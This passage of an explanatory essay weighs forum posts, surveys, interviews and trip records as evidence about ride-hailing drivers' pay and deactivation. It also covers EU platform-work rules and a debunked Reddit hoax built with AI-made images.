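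Drivers who can't open the app often can't see what they earned. Staff used to photograph the earnings pages on drivers' phones, week by week, and type the figures into a spreadsheet. FareShare copies the records through Argyle, the service that FairFare uses, and produces a report for the lawyers. The researchers report that it cut the time to collect a driver's earnings from 25 minutes to two and a half, and the time to write the report from two or three hours to two minutes.

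In a three-month trial of the tool that began in December 2024, 178 drivers signed up. That figure counts accounts, not successful claims, and the time savings don't show that drivers received more money. Some drivers were alarmed when linking their accounts triggered a security warning from the platform. The union's lawyers could also use the raw trip data to check the information that companies gave them in a dispute, a use for which the researchers hadn't originally built the tool.

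### The EU's new rules

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers dispatch and deactivation. It requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor or make decisions about them, and lets workers contest significant decisions. Only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The directive also presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

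Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and a few, including Sweden and Bulgaria, already met some of the requirements. Germany and Denmark had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws in the process.

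Where the directive does apply, courts will have to decide, as the judges in Amsterdam did, how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. An employee who approves 200 suspensions an hour could satisfy a careless reading of the rule. According to PPC Land, however, the Dutch regulator's 2025 draft guidance requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use it when warranted. The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule behind both the Dutch rulings and the €825 million fine.

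Dispatch will be harder to review than deactivation. A deactivation has a date and usually a stated reason, but a driver whose offers slowly get worse has no single decision to contest. Wang (2026) makes this point in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* about freelancers on sites such as Upwork, who may be losing invitations because of a lower ranking or because demand has fallen. Wang suggests that platforms should keep dated records of changes in a worker's ranking or eligibility, together with the work available at the time. Such records could show a driver whether airport trips had become scarce for everyone or only for her.

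## How forum evidence compares with interviews, surveys and records

Courts and regulators have examined only a few cities and a few kinds of decision, so forum posts are still the quickest source for many questions about pay and dispatch. Their reliability depends partly on who writes them.

### Who posts

Most drivers don't seem to belong to a forum. Yao and colleagues compared an estimate of 750,000 American Uber drivers in 2017 with the roughly 68,000 members of r/uberdrivers, or 9%. A footnote in the same paper appears to put the membership at 165,000, which would be 22%. Both shares are probably too high, because passengers, people in other countries and former drivers can also join. The forum gets only about 40 new posts a day, so very few members start a discussion on any given day.

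Of the 20 gig workers interviewed for one study, 16 belonged to an online group, including all five who worked full-time. The other four all worked part-time. People who depend on the work may have more reason to join, but the researchers had recruited all five full-time workers online, which could also explain the pattern. Ten of the 16 members had discovered their groups by accident, through a search engine or a friend, which suggests that grievances aren't the only reason people join.

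No published survey appears to have compared what forum members and other drivers say about pay or deactivation. Maffie's *The Role of Digital Communities in Organizing Gig Workers* comes closest, with a survey of 450 ride-hailing drivers. Those who interacted more often with other workers online had a higher opinion of what unions can achieve and were more interested in joining a drivers' association. Online groups may have persuaded them, or drivers who already liked unions may have been more likely to seek out other workers online. Either way, the views of frequent posters would be a poor guide to what other drivers think of unions.

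Reddit has its own skew towards graduates, men and people under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025). Overall, 26% of US adults use it, up from 18% in 2021, but the share is about 40% among graduates and 15% among people with no education beyond high school.

Benner, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *On-demand and On-the-edge*, surveyed 643 ride-hailing and delivery workers in San Francisco in February and March 2020. They recruited them through six apps, at times and places chosen to match where the work happens, until the pandemic stopped the survey about 60% of the way through. Men made up 86% of the sample, so Reddit's male skew probably distorts the picture of drivers less than it would for most occupations. Reddit's skew toward younger users is more of a problem for ride-hailing, where the median worker was 40, than for delivery, where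 the median was 31.

Language is probably the largest gap in the forum evidence. In San Francisco, 56% of the workers were born abroad, and Brazilians were the largest group among them. NELP notes that ride-hailing drivers in King County, which includes Seattle, are three times more likely to be immigrants than workers in general. Immigrants who don't write English well are unlikely to post on an English-language forum.

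Contented drivers are also missing because few people post about an ordinary day. In Anderson and colleagues' national survey, 78% of gig workers rated their experience positively. A post about a good week would have added nothing to the Reddit totals, because the researchers prompted their model to list only concerns.

It is harder to tell how well forums represent people who have quit. Fewer than a fifth of the Californian app workers whom Iley and colleagues interviewed in 2022 and 2023 were still doing the work in 2025. Some former drivers stay on the forums and their old posts remain, but a driver who found a better job after two months may never have joined.

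Researchers often can't tell who is behind a forum account. According to *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workplace surveillance, most Reddit posts on that subject probably come from throwaway accounts, which people use briefly and then abandon. Researchers can't easily ask these posters follow-up questions or tell whether two complaints come from the same person.

### Why deactivation looks rare on Reddit and common in surveys

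Unfair or unclear deactivation ranks sixteenth among the 20 kinds of complaint listed in *QuaLLM*, with 850 of the 58,728 concerns counted on Reddit, or 1.4%. Adding the 990 concerns about false passenger complaints, some of which can lead to deactivation, raises the share to 3.1%. Yet 66% of the California drivers who answered Rideshare Drivers United's survey had lost access at some point, as had 31% of Human Rights Watch's Texan respondents. Drivers' organisations have also campaigned for laws against unfair removal.

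These figures are compatible because the Reddit figure is a share of complaints and the survey figures are shares of workers. A driver sees a fare on every trip but may lose access to the platform only once in several years. If 1,000 drivers each complete 2,000 trips a year, and one trip in 1,000 leads to a post about pay, they write 2,000 posts about pay. If the platform also deactivates 150 of those drivers and each writes one post about it, deactivation makes up only 7% of the complaints, although it affects 15% of the drivers.

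The prompts probably lowered the Reddit figure further. The generation prompt gave fares, routes, incentive programmes and driver preferences as examples of what to look for, but neither it nor the four themes in the classification prompt mentioned deactivation. The model counted deactivation only within the fairness theme. If it had filed a complaint such as "they won't tell me why I'm blocked" under transparency, it would probably have put it in that theme's "Other" category.

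About 24,000 concerns, or 41% of the total, fell into "Other" categories, which the researchers did not break down. If only 5% of those were about deactivation, the number of deactivation concerns would rise from 850 to about 2,050, or 3.5% of all concerns. *QuaLLM* acknowledges that errors caused by profanity may have biased the selection of posts. This could affect the deactivation count, because drivers who have just lost their income may well swear more than drivers who are confused about a bonus.

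Deactivated workers may also leave the forums. A driver whom Uber has permanently removed no longer needs advice about surge pricing and might write one angry post before leaving, while someone still driving can complain about fares for years. But a locked-out driver also has an urgent reason to ask for help. Nobody has followed the same accounts before and after deactivation, so we can't tell which effect is larger.

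The surveys have the opposite problem, since an invitation from an organisation that fights deactivations attracts people who have been through one. Benner and colleagues' survey is a useful check because its main sample didn't come from forums, adverts or drivers' organisations. In it, 27% said that the app deactivated them or threatened to when they declined offers, and fewer than half of those who had been deactivated thought the process was handled fairly. The 27% includes threats, leaves out deactivations for other reasons, and misses people who could no longer log in. The sample also represents the work done in the city rather than everyone who does it, so it includes many people who work long hours. Still, the survey suggests that losing access, or being threatened with it, was a common worry among San Francisco's regular drivers and couriers.

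That worry can affect people who never lose access. SOC, a coalition of American labour unions, surveyed 906 ride-hailing drivers through Facebook and Instagram adverts in 2023. Of the 96 in Illinois, 78% said they had continued an unsafe ride because of a concern about deactivation. Other surveys use wording so broad that worry and loss of access are hard to separate. The Quint, an Indian news site, reports that 87% of delivery workers in one survey said blocked IDs and deactivation had affected them negatively "in some way or the other".

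The prompts and the difference between trips and careers probably explain most of the gap. The way drivers were recruited is a good reason to doubt that 66% of California's drivers had been deactivated, but not a reason to accept 1.4% as the size of the problem. Setting priorities by the Reddit ranking would put deactivation below navigation faults, which came up more often, even though a navigation fault wastes a few minutes and deactivation takes away a driver's income.

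### Whether the platform keeps most of the fare

Forum members often claim that the platform keeps more of the fare than the driver does. The Reddit counts include 1,025 concerns about drivers' share of the fare, and the researchers give the example of a driver who put that share at "like 25%". Another driver wrote that passengers reported paying $40 to $60 for surge rides that earned him about $6, which would be 10% to 15% of the fare.

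Trip records from Colorado and Britain show that Uber keeps most of the fare on some trips, but not on average. In Colorado, Uber kept 80% or more of some fares, but its overall share peaked at about 44%. British drivers got less than half the fare on some trips after dynamic pricing began, but 75% on average.

A milder complaint, that Uber now takes more than it used to, is better supported. Binns and colleagues found that only 46% of the British drivers still averaged at least 75% of the fare, the share they had all received under the fixed commission. The other 54% could accurately say on a forum that their share had fallen, even though the mean across all trips hadn't changed.

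Drivers are more likely to post on forums about extreme trips than ordinary ones because of how they learn what passengers paid. One driver at the Oxford researchers' workshop had learned that a passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Uber has since banned drivers from asking, so they depend more on passengers who bring up the price themselves, and those who feel overcharged are more likely to do so. In the British records, Uber also took larger cuts of higher fares, so the rides that passengers complain about are the ones on which drivers tend to get the smallest share.

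A second filter is the driver's decision whether to post. Suppose drivers get less than half the fare on 50 trips out of 1,000, and they post about one in ten of those trips but only one in 500 of the rest. The forum then receives five posts about the first group and roughly two about the second. About 70% of the posts show the driver getting less than half the fare, although this happened on only 5% of trips.

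Drivers also usually count insurance as part of Uber's cut. If it is included, the forum claim may be true on average in a few American cities, but Len Sherman's evidence for this comes from only three drivers.

The forum complaint was still useful because it was one reason Binns and colleagues measured Uber's take rate. Drivers had suspected that Uber was hiding larger cuts behind an unchanged commission.

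### Two methods that shaped each other

Rao and colleagues (2025) combine nine interviews with the Reddit counts and write that the Reddit results "strongly reinforce" what interviewees told them. But the interviews and the Reddit analysis influenced each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if nine drivers in the north-eastern United States and thousands of strangers online had arrived at the same complaints independently.

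The researchers first browsed Reddit to learn what drivers discussed. They searched the Uber and Lyft forums for phrases such as "surge pricing", "take rate" and "upfront price", and used screenshots from those discussions in the interviews. They recruited through paid adverts on the same forums and posts in Facebook groups, WhatsApp groups and on Craigslist, so some of the nine participants may have been forum members.

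The interviews then influenced the Reddit analysis. Early interview themes and previous research shaped the prompt that was used to sort the Reddit concerns. The prompt's examples include unclear surge boundaries and a misleading destination filter, both of which interviewees had complained about. At the end, the researchers regrouped the Reddit concerns under headings taken from the interviews. Given these steps, it is unsurprising that the Reddit results matched the interviews.

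Two methods that share a design can also miss the same subject. The interview screenshots covered matching, pay, routes, promotions, acceptance rates, ratings and tiers, but apparently not deactivation. The Reddit prompts didn't mention it either, and the final regrouping left it out. Both halves of the paper therefore contain little about deactivation.

The relative sizes of the Reddit counts are more independent evidence, because nothing in the design guaranteed that the model would list 6,679 concerns about bonuses. If forum members had hardly mentioned bonuses, the count would have been low. The interviews are nearly the only source for how drivers cope and what they want changed. Rao and colleagues say they mostly limited the Reddit analysis to harms because that is what people discussed there.

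Many interview studies recruit from forums, including those by Lee and Zhang and their colleagues. *Gig2Gether* (2025), a study of data-sharing among gig workers, recruited through three Reddit forums, but also through Nextdoor, Craigslist, contacts from earlier studies and flyers given to Uber drivers at airports. Mixing sources like this helps, especially if researchers report whether forum recruits answered differently from the rest. Asking open questions before showing any screenshots would also help.

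Benner and colleagues' survey provides a more independent check on one popular folk theory, that refusing offers leads to fewer or worse ones. In San Francisco, 49% of delivery workers and 36% of ride-hailing drivers said the app stopped offering them work for a while after they declined offers. A British driver at the Oxford workshop said that when no jobs came, he wondered whether it was because he had just rejected two, and felt he had better accept the next one "whether it suits me or not".

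So the belief is common well beyond Reddit. But these workers, like forum members, can't see other people's offers, so their agreement doesn't show that the theory is true.

### A fabricated whistleblower

In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claimed to be a developer who was leaving a food delivery company. The post alleged that the company gave couriers a "desperation score" and used it to hide well-paid orders from those who regularly accepted $3 orders without hesitation. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X got more than 36 million views, according to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

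Platformer's reporter contacted the author, who sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page technical document, supposedly from Uber. The document, which at first fooled the reporter, described the desperation score in formulas and charts and proposed listening through couriers' phones for crying and arguments. But Google's Gemini, which can detect a watermark in images made with Google's AI, indicated that AI had made or edited most or all of the badge. A former ride-hailing engineer also found mistakes in the document. When the reporter asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the author ended the conversation and later deleted his account on the messaging app.

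Pringle (2026), in *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim that a major delivery app gives drivers*, reports that DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said he would fire anyone who tolerated such a culture. The denials from DoorDash and Uber Eats wouldn't be enough on their own to discard the post as evidence, but the fake badge and the source's refusal to identify himself are good reasons to do so. Some readers suspected that AI had also written the original post, because its English was much better than in the author's replies, but the badge and the refusal don't establish whether it did.

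The post fooled people partly because it resembled what workers and researchers already suspected. The British courier Claude had a similar theory, that the app learned what he would accept, and Dubal had argued that platforms could tailor pay in this way. Engadget points to real mistreatment, including the use of tips to subsidise base pay. Exposing the hoax removes one piece of supposed evidence that platforms personalise pay, but doesn't show that none do.

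A count based on drivers' forums might have missed the original post, which Complex reports appeared in r/confession, a general forum. Even if the post had been in the data, the *QuaLLM* method should have listed each of its main claims once, however many upvotes it had. A researcher who read only the most popular posts would have been much more likely to give it too much weight.

The greater risk is that thousands of people read the same false story and some repeat it as fact. *QuaLLM* suggests that misinformation may average out over millions of posts. That is reasonable for unrelated mistakes, such as when one driver exaggerates a loss and another forgets to mention a bonus, but not for repeated ones. Anyone studying posts from 2026 should check when a term such as "desperation score" first appeared, and treat later uses with suspicion unless the writer adds information of their own.

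Fake accounts are harder to screen out. The supposed whistleblower used a new account with a throwaway-style name, but genuine workers also use throwaway accounts when they fear reprisals. Screenshots were once among the best evidence on forums, but they are becoming easier to fake. Platformer notes that someone can now generate a long technical report in minutes and a badge in seconds, and a false fare receipt would be easier to make than either. Trip records that researchers obtain directly from a platform are much harder to invent.

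### What each kind of evidence is good for

The table rates each source on five tasks: spotting a new problem early, explaining workers' reasons, estimating how many workers it affects (prevalence), measuring how much money or time it costs them (magnitude), and establishing its cause. The ratings assume a typical careful study. A random survey sample or an experiment can do better than the table suggests.

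| Evidence | Early warning | Workers' reasons | Prevalence | Magnitude | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Strong, often within days of a change | Good for people who post | Weak, even with a million comments | Weak, because extreme trips attract attention | Weak, mostly folk theories |
| Interviews | Fair | Strong | Weak | Weak, unless workers kept records | Weak |
| Surveys | Weak, since someone must know what to ask | Fair | Good with a random sample, otherwise rough | Fair, but dependent on memory | Weak |
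| Pooled trip records | Fair once drivers are sharing data | Weak | Fair, but limited to volunteers | Strong for pay and waiting | Fair for before-and-after changes |
| Platforms' internal data | Strong for the company, rarely available outside it | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong when the company runs experiments |
| Court and official records | Usually late | Weak | Strong only where companies must report every case | Fair | Good for a company's rules and procedures |
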